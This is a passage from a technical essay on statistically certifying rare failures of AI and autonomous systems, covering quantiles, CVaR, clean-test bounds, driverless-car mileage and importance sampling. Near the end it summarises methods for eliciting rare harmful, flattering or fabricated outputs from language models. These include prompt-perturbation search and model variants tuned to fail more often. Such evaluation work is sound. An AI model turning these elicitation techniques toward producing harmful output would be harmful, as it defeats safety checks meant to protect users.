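Feng and colleagues build this uncertainty into a test of whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. Their formula implies that the company would need about 30 million human-labelled safe answers for an even chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. If people labelled the assistant's answers directly, about 3 million would be enough. Calibrating a judge in this way saves human work only if the judge's false alarm rate is lower than the limit. That condition is easy to meet at the 25% limit in their main illustration,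 which uses 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. For deep scores, it makes more sense for people to review every flagged answer and a sample of the unflagged ones, with extra samples from groups such as kind C.

Pass-or-fail depth can be less sensitive to false alarms if they are random. With the same judge, repeated sampling would make kind A questions appear to fail about 1 time in 10,000 and kind B questions about 2 times in 10,000. Both rates are below a limit of 1 in 1,000, so the depth is still 4. But false alarms often have a pattern. All 43 false alarms in *SARSteer* came from responses that refused the request and then discussed the topic harmlessly. If one question in 10,000 always drew an answer that the judge wrongly marked as a failure, the share of questions that seemed to exceed the limit would double, and the depth would fall to 3.7.

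### Quantiles, averages and worst cases

Once each scenario has a risk score R, the assessor needs to summarize the tail in one number. People in finance call the tail quantile value at risk (VaR) and define it by the fraction α of scenarios that do not exceed it:

VaR(α) = the smallest x for which P(R ≤ x) ≥ α

For the medication assistant, the 99.9% quantile is 1 in 10,000, which is the risk on a kind B question. Kind C makes up 0.01% of questions, so all of it lies beyond this cutoff.

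CVaR, the average over the worst 1 − α of scenarios, starts from the quantile and adds the average excess:

CVaR(α) = VaR(α) + E[max(R − VaR(α), 0)] / (1 − α)

Here E means the average over all scenarios. The worst 0.1% of questions includes every kind C question, and the other nine-tenths are kind B. The average risk across this worst 0.1% is about 5 in 1,000, or 50 times the quantile.

The average should include only as much of kind B as it needs to fill the tail. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) defines CVaR this way, but many papers define it as the average of all scores at or above the quantile. That definition would include every kind B question and give 6 in 10,000, less than an eighth of the correct value. The two definitions agree when few scenarios share the same score.

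For a batch of n scenarios, the alternatives are the worst-query risk and the aggregate risk from the first section. The probability that the worst case exceeds a level t depends on the survival function S(t):

P(worst case among n > t) = 1 − (1 − S(t))ⁿ

The aggregate risk follows from the individual scores:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) … (1 − Rₙ)

In a batch of 1,000 questions, the worst case is usually 1 in 10,000, the same as the 99.9% quantile. But about 9.5% of batches contain a kind C question, which raises the average worst case to 4.9 in 1,000, close to the CVaR. In general, the average worst case among n questions never exceeds the CVaR over the worst 1/n.

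To see what a quantile hides, suppose an update makes the assistant answer every kind C question harmfully, instead of one in 20:

| Summary | Now | If every kind C answer is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% quantile | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Typical (median) worst case among 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Pass-or-fail depth, limit 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 4 |
| CVaR over the worst 0.1% | 5 in 1,000 | 100 in 1,000 |
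| Overall failure rate | 7 in a million | 102 in a million |
| Aggregate risk over 1,000 questions | 0.7% | 9.7% |

The three measures that depend on a cutoff don't change, although the assistant gives 1,000 harmful answers a day instead of 70. Worst-case measures can also mislead when every question has a low risk. If the company made kind C as safe as kind B, no question would have a risk above 1 in 10,000, but 10 million questions a day would still produce about 20 harmful answers.

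CVaR has this advantage only when the scores are continuous. Bourigault and colleagues show that when failures are rarer than the chosen tail, CVaR can carry the same information as the mean. With the medication assistant's yes/no labels, for example, the worst 0.1% of answers contains every harmful answer plus some safe ones, so the CVaR is the overall failure rate multiplied by 1,000. The 99.9% quantile of the same labels is zero.

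### Rescaling the score

Quantiles do have a clear advantage over CVaR when an assessor replaces the risk score with its logarithm, its square root or any other increasing function of it. The scenarios stay in the same order, so the quantile's value changes but the system with the lower quantile still has the lower one, and the depth of a given limit stays the same. CVaR is an average, so it depends on the distances between scores, and the same change can affect which system looks safer.

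Suppose that assistant X fails 1 time in 10 on half of its worst questions and 1 time in 10,000 on the other half, while assistant Y fails 1 time in 50 on each of its worst questions. X's average risk is 5% and Y's is 2%, so Y is safer. If the assessor converts each risk to nines before averaging, X gets 2.5 nines and Y gets 1.7, so X looks safer. Averaging the failure probabilities before taking the logarithm avoids this, because the average of the probabilities is a real failure rate.

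For scores that aren't probabilities, there may be no right scale. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave eleven language models 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three judge models rated each response for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability. The researchers combined the ratings into a harm score H between 0 and 1, converted it to −ln(1 − H), and ranked the models by CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked safest at 1.69, and Llama 3.1 405B ranked last at 8.40.

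On this logarithmic scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than Qwen3, at 3.87 against 3.90. With the unconverted scores, Qwen3 was slightly ahead, at 0.967 against 0.971. The gaps are small enough to be noise, but the responses and ratings are the same, so the reversal comes entirely from the rescaling. Abhishek and colleagues describe their scores as meaningful only as an ordering. A quantile requires only an ordering, while CVaR also requires the distances between scores to be meaningful.

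They argue that averages conceal tail risk, but their results are weak evidence for this. Average score and CVaR rank the models in the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. Whenever two models' CVaRs differ at least twofold, their averages differ by an even larger factor. The judging also involved a conflict of interest, because two of the three judges were among the models tested, one of which was the winner. Removing Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge reversed the order of only three of the 55 pairs of models, but no humans checked the ratings.

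### Quantiles and CVaR in use

Entesari and Fazlyab wanted to fine-tune a model on new tasks without making it less safe. They prove that a limit on average harm doesn't control the tail. For example, a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the average risk still allows 1% of prompts to fail nearly one time in ten. Their method instead limits the share of safety examples on which the model gets worse by more than a set amount. This has the same form as a pass-or-fail depth, and it also doesn't limit how much worse the model can get on the examples that exceed that amount.

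They tested the method on 700 harmful prompts, counting a response as harmful if the moderation model's score was above 0.4. When half of the fine-tuning examples for a small Qwen model were harmful, ordinary fine-tuning left 54.6% of responses above the threshold, and the new method left 34.0%. The 90th percentile of the scores fell from 0.89 to 0.73, but the 99th percentile only fell from 0.99 to 0.95. The yes/no count doesn't show that the improvement was much smaller among the worst responses. Summaries of the tail also can't distinguish between systems once the scores there reach the top of the scale. For a Llama model, the higher quantiles were close to 1 under every method, so the researchers reported the median instead.

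Karimi and colleagues compared quantiles and CVaR directly, as goals for a language model to pursue when it writes decision programs. Their method, called TAILOR, minimizes the CVaR of the difference in cost between the new program and the existing one, over the worst 5% of workloads. For each goal, they had the model write programs in five separate runs and tested them on workloads from later days. These are the averages for the task of accepting requests:

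| Goal | Average improvement | Change on the worst 5% of workloads |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 29.8% | 9.2% worse |
| 95th percentile of the difference | 12.3% | 4.1% better |
| 99th percentile of the difference | 8.7% | 4.6% better |
| CVaR over the worst 5% | 12.3% | 6.0% better |

Across three tasks, programs written to minimize CVaR improved the worst 5% by 46% to 62% more than those written for the 95th percentile. Part of this advantage is expected, because the comparison uses the measure that TAILOR optimizes. The percentile results also varied a lot between runs. Still, CVaR matched the 95th percentile's average improvement on this task and did better in the tail. Optimizing the mean gave more than twice the average improvement, so it is the better choice for anyone who cares only about the average.

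CVaR also supports guarantees that quantiles don't. The average over the worst workloads is at least as high as the average over all of them, so if the new program costs less than the old one on average over the 5% of workloads where it compares worst, it must cost less overall. CVaR is subadditive, meaning that the CVaR of a sum is never more than the sum of the CVaRs. Karimi and colleagues use this to show that a new program with a negative CVaR difference has lower regret in the tail, without calculating the ideal decisions. Quantiles aren't subadditive. If two faults each affect a different 4% of workloads, the 95% quantile of each fault's cost is zero, but together they affect 8% of workloads, so the 95% quantile of their combined cost is above zero.

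All these results are shallow on a tail-depth score. The worst 5% begins at depth 1.3, and the 99th percentile is depth 2. With 700 prompts, the 99th percentile depends on about seven of them. Karimi and colleagues used about 28,000 workloads per task, but their certification method has a margin of about one percentage point, so it can't certify much beyond depth 2. By comparison, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites a design target in commercial aviation of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, though only as an analogy, since AI developers lack the accident records that would make such a target meaningful. In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results.

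At these depths, the medication assistant would look excellent. Its 95% and 99% quantiles are both 1 in a million. Its CVaR over the worst 5% is 1.2 in 10,000, and most of that comes from kind C, so CVaR can reflect a danger far beyond its cutoff, but an estimate of it can do so only if the test includes the dangerous questions. A random sample of 901 questions, the size of SHARP's prompt set, has a 91% chance of including no kind C question, and the estimated CVaR would then be about 2 in 100,000, roughly a sixth of the true value.

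## How deep ordinary testing can reach

The most direct way to test the medication assistant is to draw questions at random from the base distribution, check every answer and count the harmful ones. This requires no theory about where the failures are. However, each extra nine of reliability takes ten times as many questions to test, because failures at that level are ten times rarer.

### What a clean test shows

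Suppose that n independent scenarios produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is almost exactly e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. The limit is therefore:

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 scenarios without a failure, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, or three nines of reliability. If the failure rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would finish without a failure. The 95% is not the probability that the system meets the limit, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

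The medication assistant's actual reliability is 5.2 nines, so 98% of tests with 3,000 questions would come out clean, but each clean test would support a claim of only three nines. That caution is justified because 74% of these tests contain no kind C question, so about that many would still come out clean if an update made the assistant answer every kind C question harmfully.

| Claim | Clean scenarios needed for 95% confidence | Chance that the medication assistant gets through them without a failure |
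|---|---|---|
| Three nines | 2,995 | 98% |
| Four nines | 29,956 | 81% |
| Five nines | 299,572 | 12% |

The assistant would usually fail the five-nines test, although its true score is above five. The company can allow for some failures by making the test longer. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two, so a test that allows one failure needs about 474,000 questions to show five nines. The company must choose the length in advance, because a tester who keeps adding questions until the result looks good will overstate the confidence. The assistant's true failure rate is only 30% below the five-nines limit, so the company needs about 3 million questions for an even chance of passing.

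### Bounding a tail quantile

The same reasoning works for risk scores. Let q be the tail quantile that only a fraction e of scenarios exceeds. A random scenario has a score of q or less with probability 1 − e, so all n scores are that low with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Otherwise, at least one score is above q, and the largest observed score is then an upper bound on the quantile. The confidence in this bound is:

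confidence = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Bounding the 99.9% quantile with 95% confidence takes 2,995 scenarios, and bounding the 99.999% quantile takes 299,572, the same numbers as in the table. The bound holds whatever the shape of the tail, but it assumes that the assessor knows each scenario's risk score.

The bound can also be very loose. The medication assistant's true 99.9% quantile is 1 in 10,000. In 74% of tests with 3,000 questions, the largest score equals this value. In the other 26%, at least one kind C question appears and the bound rises to 1 in 20, which is valid but 500 times the true quantile. We can't tell from either result how common kind C is.

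### The cost of a precise estimate

Showing that a rate is below a limit is cheaper than measuring it. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within a tenth takes about 10 million runs. For a rare failure, the standard error ε, which is the typical size of the sampling error, gives the number of runs:

n ≈ p / ε²

Estimating a failure rate of p = 0.00001 with a standard error of ε = 0.000001 takes n = 10 million trials. Such a test produces about 100 failures, and the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of that number, or 10%. "Within a tenth" refers to one standard error, so a 95% interval would extend about 20% either way.

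A score in nines rarely needs that much precision, because a 20% error in the failure rate shifts the score by only about 0.1. Ten failures would be enough to estimate the score to within about 0.3 nines with 95% confidence, and observing them would take about a million runs at this failure rate.

### Repeats and near-duplicates

All these numbers assume that every scenario is a separate random draw. If the testers ask 30 questions 100 times each, they still collect 3,000 answers, but the chance of including a kind C question falls from 26% to 0.3%. A standard formula in survey statistics converts N answers, with m answers to each question, into an equivalent number of separate questions:

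effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same question, which is about 0.036 for the medication assistant. Asking 100,000 questions 100 times each would therefore produce ten million answers but measure the overall failure rate only about as precisely as asking 2.2 million different questions once each. If a question always produced the same result, ρ would be 1 and asking it 100 times would give no more information than asking it once.

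Real errors often repeat. In Kim and colleagues' tests, one model kept applying the same mistaken unit conversion whenever a recipe used one cup of water, and another repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Taking a majority vote over more answers removed incidental errors but left these repeated ones. Asking a question many times helps measure the risk of error on that question, but it reveals little about untested questions.

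Near-duplicates cause the same problem less visibly. Three thousand versions of the ibuprofen question with different names and ages would mostly test one piece of knowledge. In driving, successive moments are near-duplicates. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, include an invented log of a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. The monitor makes six successive decisions while the distance to an object shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 metres. Their basic model counts every decision as an independent trial, which they acknowledge is only an approximation.

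Even truly independent scenarios can leave a dangerous region untested. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore keep a separate estimate for each situation, such as heavy rain for a camera system, along with a measure of how little evidence supports it:

uncertainty = W / (number of observations + W)

W is usually 2 when the only outcomes are success and failure. A typical test of 3,000 questions contains about 2,970 of kind A, 30 of kind B and none of kind C. The uncertainty is 0.07% for kind A, 6% for kind B and 100% for kind C. The pooled claim of three nines does not show this difference. Showing that kind C fails less than 1 time in 1,000 would take 2,995 kind C questions with no failures, and testers would have to sample about 30 million questions at random to get that many. They can find them sooner by sampling kind C more often than it occurs.

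### The miles needed for driverless cars

The best-known application of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as American drivers, whose fatality rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the answer is 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

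Allowing for some deaths makes the distances much longer. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. An 80% chance of demonstrating that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, and demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion. Less severe outcomes are easier to measure because they are more common. For reported injuries, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars matched the human rate, and detecting a 20% improvement would take 161 million.

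Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars. Fleets have since grown far beyond what they assumed. Waymo, which runs taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It drove 50.7 million of them in the last three months, more than twice what RAND's imagined fleet would drive in a year. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months and 8.8 billion would take 43 years. But most of Waymo's miles came after release, in a public taxi service, so they don't refute RAND's conclusion about testing before release.

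Waymo compares its crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The evidence is strong for injuries in general. Waymo raises the human benchmark for injury crashes because about 32% of these crashes go unreported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

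The published percentages imply that Waymo had three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three could be low by chance, but the true average is unlikely to be above nine, so the reduction is probably at least 85% if the benchmark is right.

The mileage establishes very little about deaths alone. Waymo's published totals combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether the cars meet RAND's condition of no deaths. Even with no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate in 2013. Waymo said alongside its March 2026 figures that it had driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes.

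The figures cover ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas and exclude freeways, whereas RAND's benchmark covers all American roads. The figures also combine miles driven by many versions of the software. That is reasonable for judging Waymo's overall effect on safety, but a tail-depth score for the current version would need evidence that the older versions' miles still apply.

### Why testing alone runs out

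Engineers made the argument about test length long before driverless cars. Littlewood and Strigini set it out in 1993 for software that lives depend on, and Butler and Finelli made a similar case in aerospace. Ladkin, in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), is disappointed that the RAND work mentions neither pair.

Bloomfield and Rushby restate the argument in the 2025 revision of *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). If a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has about a 50% chance of running another n hours without failing. One way to derive this is to assume that every failure probability was equally likely before the test. The chance of n more hours without failure is then (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is close to one half.

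One aircraft would need around 115,000 years to fly the billion hours in aviation's target for catastrophic failures, and 1,000 aircraft flying continuously would still need more than a century. Bloomfield and Rushby add that even a target of 1 in 1,000 is demanding, because testers must sample from an accurate base distribution, reproduce the real operating environment and recognize every failure, and the future must resemble the past.

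Ordinary testing can reach some targets. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a threshold of one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects, and about 30,000 attempts without a failure would demonstrate it. Language models can also answer questions much faster than aircraft can accumulate flight hours. At 10 million questions a day, the medication assistant would need 300 days to answer the 3 billion questions required for a claim of nine nines. However, someone would have to check the answers reliably, and the questions would have to match those that people ask later. For software like this, those two requirements will probably limit testing before the supply of questions does.

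Aircraft makers reach their targets by combining tests with a detailed understanding of the design, which gives them grounds to believe, before testing begins, that the system has few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for current AI, because training produces internal workings that nobody can inspect in the same way. They recommend surrounding the AI with simpler components that can catch its mistakes.

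### Adding cautious prior knowledge

Bayesian statistics can combine test results with earlier evidence, but it normally requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, which few assessors could justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as being 90% confident that a system meets its design target. The assessor then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the final claim.

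For a clean test, the worst prior is simple. Suppose the assessor has confidence a that the failure rate is at most t, and wants to claim that it is at most b, a less demanding limit. The worst prior puts probability a on a rate of exactly t, which makes a clean test as unlikely as possible for a system that meets the target. It puts the rest just above b, which makes a clean test as likely as possible for a system that breaks the limit. After n clean scenarios:

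confidence = a(1 − t)ⁿ / [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose the medication company is 90% confident before testing that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million. It would then need about 83,000 clean questions, instead of about 300,000, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

The test can be shorter only because of that initial confidence, which is mistaken here, since the true rate is 7 in a million. The company's final claim still happens to be true. But an assistant with a failure rate of 1 in 50,000, twice the limit, would have a 19% chance of passing the shorter test, compared with a 1 in 400 chance of passing the longer one. The method makes conservative assumptions about anything the assessor leaves unspecified, but it assumes that the beliefs the assessor does state are correct.

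Bloomfield and Rushby describe a larger gain. If an assessor is 95% confident that a system has no faults, then after n hours without failure, the probability that it runs another 10n hours without failing is at least 96%, even under the worst prior. But the initial confidence already implies at least a 95% chance that the system will never fail, so in the worst case the test adds only about one percentage point. This approach makes sense for an aircraft controller when engineers have checked its design in detail. For a language model, the initial confidence would have to come mainly from earlier tests and similar models, which is much weaker support.

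Bloomfield and Rushby also describe "bootstrapping", in which each period of safe use supports a claim about a longer one. For example, 10,000 hours of testing might support 100,000 hours of use in the first year, and that year's record would support use in the next. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that early users face more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but argue that the risk is tolerable if the initial confidence is well founded.

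### When missing details make a cautious method optimistic

Salako and Muhammad tested how much a conservative conclusion depends on the detail in the data. Their driving monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. They compared an assessor who knows the type of each failure with one who knows only how many failures occurred. Both start with 90% confidence that the monitor meets a target of about one failure in 9 billion decisions.

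The missing labels make no difference until the monitor fails. Suppose it makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in a particular limit, and then fails once. The assessor without labels needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain that confidence. The assessor with labels needs about 10 trillion, even after assuming that each type of failure has at least a tiny probability, and without that assumption no number of further correct decisions is enough.

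This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs limit only the total failure rate, so a monitor that meets the target might never make one of the two types of error. In that case, a single error of that type would show that the monitor doesn't meet the target, and the worst-case confidence would drop to zero. Counting failures without their types hides this possibility. The method's guarantee of caution holds only for the data and the statistical model that went into it.

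The infinite requirement arises partly because the prior specifies too little, and few engineers would believe that a good monitor can never miss a danger. The gap between 10 billion and 10 trillion is a more useful warning, although it depends on the minimum probability Salako and Muhammad chose, as an illustration, for each failure type. They recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and reporting the lowest if the labels are missing. The medication company could avoid the problem by recording whether each harmful answer involved a dose or a combination of drugs.

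Salako and Muhammad also relaxed the assumption that decisions are independent, letting the chance of failure depend on the previous outcome. In their example with no failures, assuming independence gave the most optimistic result. When the assessor had some doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence rose at first as the clean run grew longer, but eventually fell towards zero. A very long clean run can mean that the system is reliable, or that it has stayed in easy conditions where one success tends to follow another. For example, a month of questions about colds could produce millions of safe answers without testing how the medication assistant handles transplant drugs.

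## Sampling failures more often than they occur

In an ordinary test of the medication assistant, 99% of the questions are of kind A, on which the assistant almost never fails. Testers can see more failures by asking more of the dangerous questions. The failure rate in the test is then far higher than in real use, but the testers can correct for this because they know how much they changed the mix. Importance sampling makes the correction by giving less weight to failures that the test made more common.

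Statisticians call the altered mix the proposal distribution. If a scenario x has probability P(x) in the base distribution and Q(x) in the proposal, a failure on it counts as P(x)/Q(x) failures. This ratio is the scenario's weight. In a test of 30,000 questions, 10,000 of each kind, the weights are:

| Kind of question | Share in use | Share in the test | Weight | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
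| A | 99% | 1/3 | 2.97 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.99% | 1/3 | 0.0297 | 1 |
| C | 0.01% | 1/3 | 0.0003 | 500 |

Multiplying each number of failures by its weight and adding the results gives 0.209. Dividing that by the 30,000 questions gives the true failure rate, 6.98 in a million.

### Why the correction works

Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails in a scenario and 0 if it doesn't. After n draws from the proposal, the estimate is:

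estimate = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

If R(x) is the risk in scenario x, the average of this estimate over many tests is:

Σ Q(x) × R(x) × P(x) / Q(x) = Σ P(x) × R(x)

The two Qs cancel, and the right-hand side is the ordinary failure rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is correct on average, for any proposal that gives Q(x) above zero to every scenario that can both occur and fail. If the proposal never produces one of these scenarios, the sum omits it and the estimate leaves out its failures.

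An unbiased estimate is right on average but can still be far off in any single test. About 99 in 100 of the tests above contain no kind A failure, and their estimates average 6 in a million. In the remaining 1 in 100, one kind A failure counts as 2.97 failures and adds 99 in a million to the estimate.

### The best proposal

The variance measures how much the estimate scatters from test to test. With μ for the true failure rate, it is:

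variance = (1/n) × [Σ P(x)² × R(x) / Q(x) − μ²]

The proposal that makes this smallest has Q(x) proportional to P(x) × √R(x). If every scenario either always fails or never does, the best proposal draws only failures, in proportion to how often they occur. Every draw then has weight μ, so a single draw gives μ exactly. Nobody can use this proposal, because building it requires knowing μ and all the failures in advance, but testers can try to approximate it.

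For the medication assistant, the best mix is 89.1% kind A, 8.9% kind B and 2.0% kind C. Kind C comes up 200 times as often as in real use, but the variance falls only about 5.7-fold. Estimating the failure rate with a standard error of 10% would take 2.5 million questions instead of 14.3 million. The gain is small because kind A accounts for 89% of the remaining variance, though only 14% of all failures. Every kind A question has the same tiny risk, so testers cannot pick out the ones that will fail.

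Sampling can favour failures too heavily. Kim and colleagues give a slightly different formula for the best proposal, with Q(x) proportional to P(x) × R(x), so that each scenario's share of the draws equals its share of the failures. This is right when each scenario always fails or always succeeds, but it may not reduce the variance when failures are partly a matter of chance, as they are for the medication assistant. There, the formula would make 72% of the questions kind C and 14% each of the other two kinds, and the variance would be exactly the same as with ordinary sampling, because the gain in precision for kind C would be offset by a loss for kind A.

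### Learning where the failures are

Testers don't know at the start where the failures are, so they have to learn a good proposal as they go. One way is the cross-entropy method, which gradually brings the proposal closer to the distribution of failures. Kim and colleagues applied it to their school mathematics problems, in which each name or number is a separate parameter:

1. Start from the base distribution, in which all values of a parameter are equally likely.
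2. Draw a batch of problems from the current proposal, run the model on them and keep the failures.
3. Weight each failure by P/Q, to correct for any preference that the proposal already has.
4. For each parameter, calculate the share of the weighted failures that had each value.
5. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards those shares. If the batch contained no failures, leave the proposal as it is.
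6. Do this for ten rounds.
7. Mix the base distribution back in, so that a fixed fraction λ of the final draws comes from it, and calculate the reweighted failure rate.

In a problem about harvesting fruit, for example, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came from fields with an area of 35. The area has nine possible values, so 35 starts with a probability of 11%. If each batch reflected the true pattern, that probability would rise to 18% after one round and 57% after ten. The probabilities change slowly so that one unrepresentative batch can't rule out a value that later turns out to matter.

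Step 7 limits the weights. The mixed proposal gives every scenario a probability of at least λ × P(x), so no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ at 0.1, a failure counts as at most ten. Without mixing, a failure in a scenario that the proposal had almost stopped sampling could count as thousands. Mixing also protects against focusing the proposal too narrowly. If the medication testers used the 72% mix for half their questions and the base distribution for the other half, the variance would be 3.7 times lower than with ordinary sampling.

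Kim and colleagues measured how many fewer runs they needed for a confidence interval of the same width. The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on the fruit problem, but this was an outlier. With λ at 0.1 and the largest number of votes per problem, the next largest saving was 17-fold, and the median over 17 pairings of model and problem was 4.6-fold. Four of those pairings saved less than half of their runs.

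The savings mostly grew with the number of answers in each majority vote. On the fruit problem, Gemini's saving was 1.06-fold with four answers, 2.75-fold with eight and 156-fold with sixteen. This fits the variance formula, because a vote over many answers makes each problem fail almost always or almost never, which is when concentrating on the failures helps most. A company whose users see a single answer would save much less.

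These figures also make the method look somewhat better than it would in practice. The researchers had already run the models on all the variants and stored the answers, so they knew the true failure rates. They calculated savings only for settings whose 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate in at least 98 of 100 repeated tests. An assessor with a new system doesn't know the true rate, so they can't discard the settings that fail this check.

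Despite the paper's title, none of the 17 measured pairings came close to five nines. Their failure rates at the largest number of votes ran from 0.017% (3.8 nines) to 7.2%, and seven were between 0.01% and 0.1%. There were 27 possible pairings, but nine had no failures in about 100,000 runs, so the researchers left them out, and a tenth pairing had none when eight or more answers were put to the vote. Some of these ten may well have five nines, but the method couldn't estimate their failure rates without any failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, even the largest batches, which had 100,000 problems, would contain only one failure on average.

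### Starting from near misses

Researchers who simulate traffic had already solved this problem with graded risk scores. O'Kelly and colleagues also used the cross-entropy method, but they updated the proposal without waiting for a drive that counted as dangerous. In each round, they took the drives with the lowest times to collision, for example the worst 1%, and moved the proposal towards the conditions that produced them. The worst 1% of the next round were then more dangerous, and the researchers repeated this until they reached the threshold they cared about.

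The simulated car drove about two kilometres of a Californian motorway among five other vehicles, whose behaviour came from recordings of real traffic. The proposal distribution came to favour drives in which the other vehicles boxed the car in and those behind it went about 20% faster. Sampling from it produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous drives as ordinary sampling.

The saving in total work is less clear. In one test of a car that steered by laser measurements, 100,000 drives from the learned proposal gave an estimate of 20 dangerous drives per million, with a standard error of 9. The same number of ordinary drives gave the same estimate with a standard error of 14. But this comparison leaves out the 500,000 drives used to learn the proposal. With all 600,000 drives, ordinary sampling would have had a standard error of about 5. Learning can reduce the total work if testers can reuse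 the settings or the proposal. The researchers did transfer their settings to a camera-based car, for which learning took only 20,000 drives.

For the camera-based car, the proposal's estimates were lower than those from ordinary sampling at all four thresholds. At one threshold, the proposal's estimate was 190 in a million and ordinary sampling's was 432, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. The other gaps are within normal sampling error, and the four thresholds share the same drives, so the pattern could be due to chance. It would also appear if the proposal was missing some kinds of dangerous traffic.

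Shuo Feng and colleagues reported a much larger speed-up, of 1,000 to 100,000 times, in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). They trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres, using only safety-critical moments, and tested a real car on a track among simulated traffic. Like any rate estimated from simulated traffic, theirs depends on how well the base distribution matches real drivers.

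More recent work applies similar methods to language models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also start from near misses, but they multiply probabilities instead of weighting failures. They draw a set of prompts, keep those with the worst scores, and make small random changes to them to get a new set that is at least as bad. Then they repeat the process. If they keep a tenth each time, and after four rounds half of the current set exceeds the limit, the estimated probability is:

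0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00005

This sampling method needs only the model's answers, so it works on models whose internals are secret. It was tested on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for extremely long answers, and on ten open models for long answers and endless repetition. As few as 200 runs were enough for an estimate.

A drawback of this approach is that its base distribution is artificial, since the prompts are strings of words that a fixed procedure picks from another model's vocabulary using random numbers. Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in use. The approach also requires a score that rises as prompts get closer to causing a failure. If a transplant question scores as perfectly safe until the assistant gets it wrong, small changes to other questions with worrying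 scores may never produce it.

### Making the answers fail more often

All these methods change the questions. For kind A this achieves little, because every question is equally unlikely to fail. Testers can get further by changing how the answers come about. Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and draw answers from a variant of the model that they have altered to fail more often. Each harmful answer then has the weight:

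weight = probability of the answer under the original model / probability under the variant

Suppose a variant gave harmful answers to kind A questions 1,000 times as often, without changing which harmful answers were most common. Each failure would count as a thousandth of a failure, and the testers would need only about a thousandth as many answers.

A real variant changes the probabilities of some answers much more than others, so the weights vary. Angell and colleagues limit the weights by blending the variant's word probabilities with the original model's. This limits them less than the mixing in the cross-entropy method does, because the blending happens at every word. With an equal blend, each word can at most double the weight, so the weight of a 100-word answer can reach 2¹⁰⁰. They also restrict how much of each answer the variant generates, so that fewer words contribute to the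 weight. They then use the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the prompts to choose the settings, and apply the same settings to every prompt.

On the 313 harmful requests from the first section, the method's estimates from 1,000 answers per request generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. The researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and say that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method also worked on 20 prompts each for flattery and made-up facts, with a larger advantage for the rarer behaviour.

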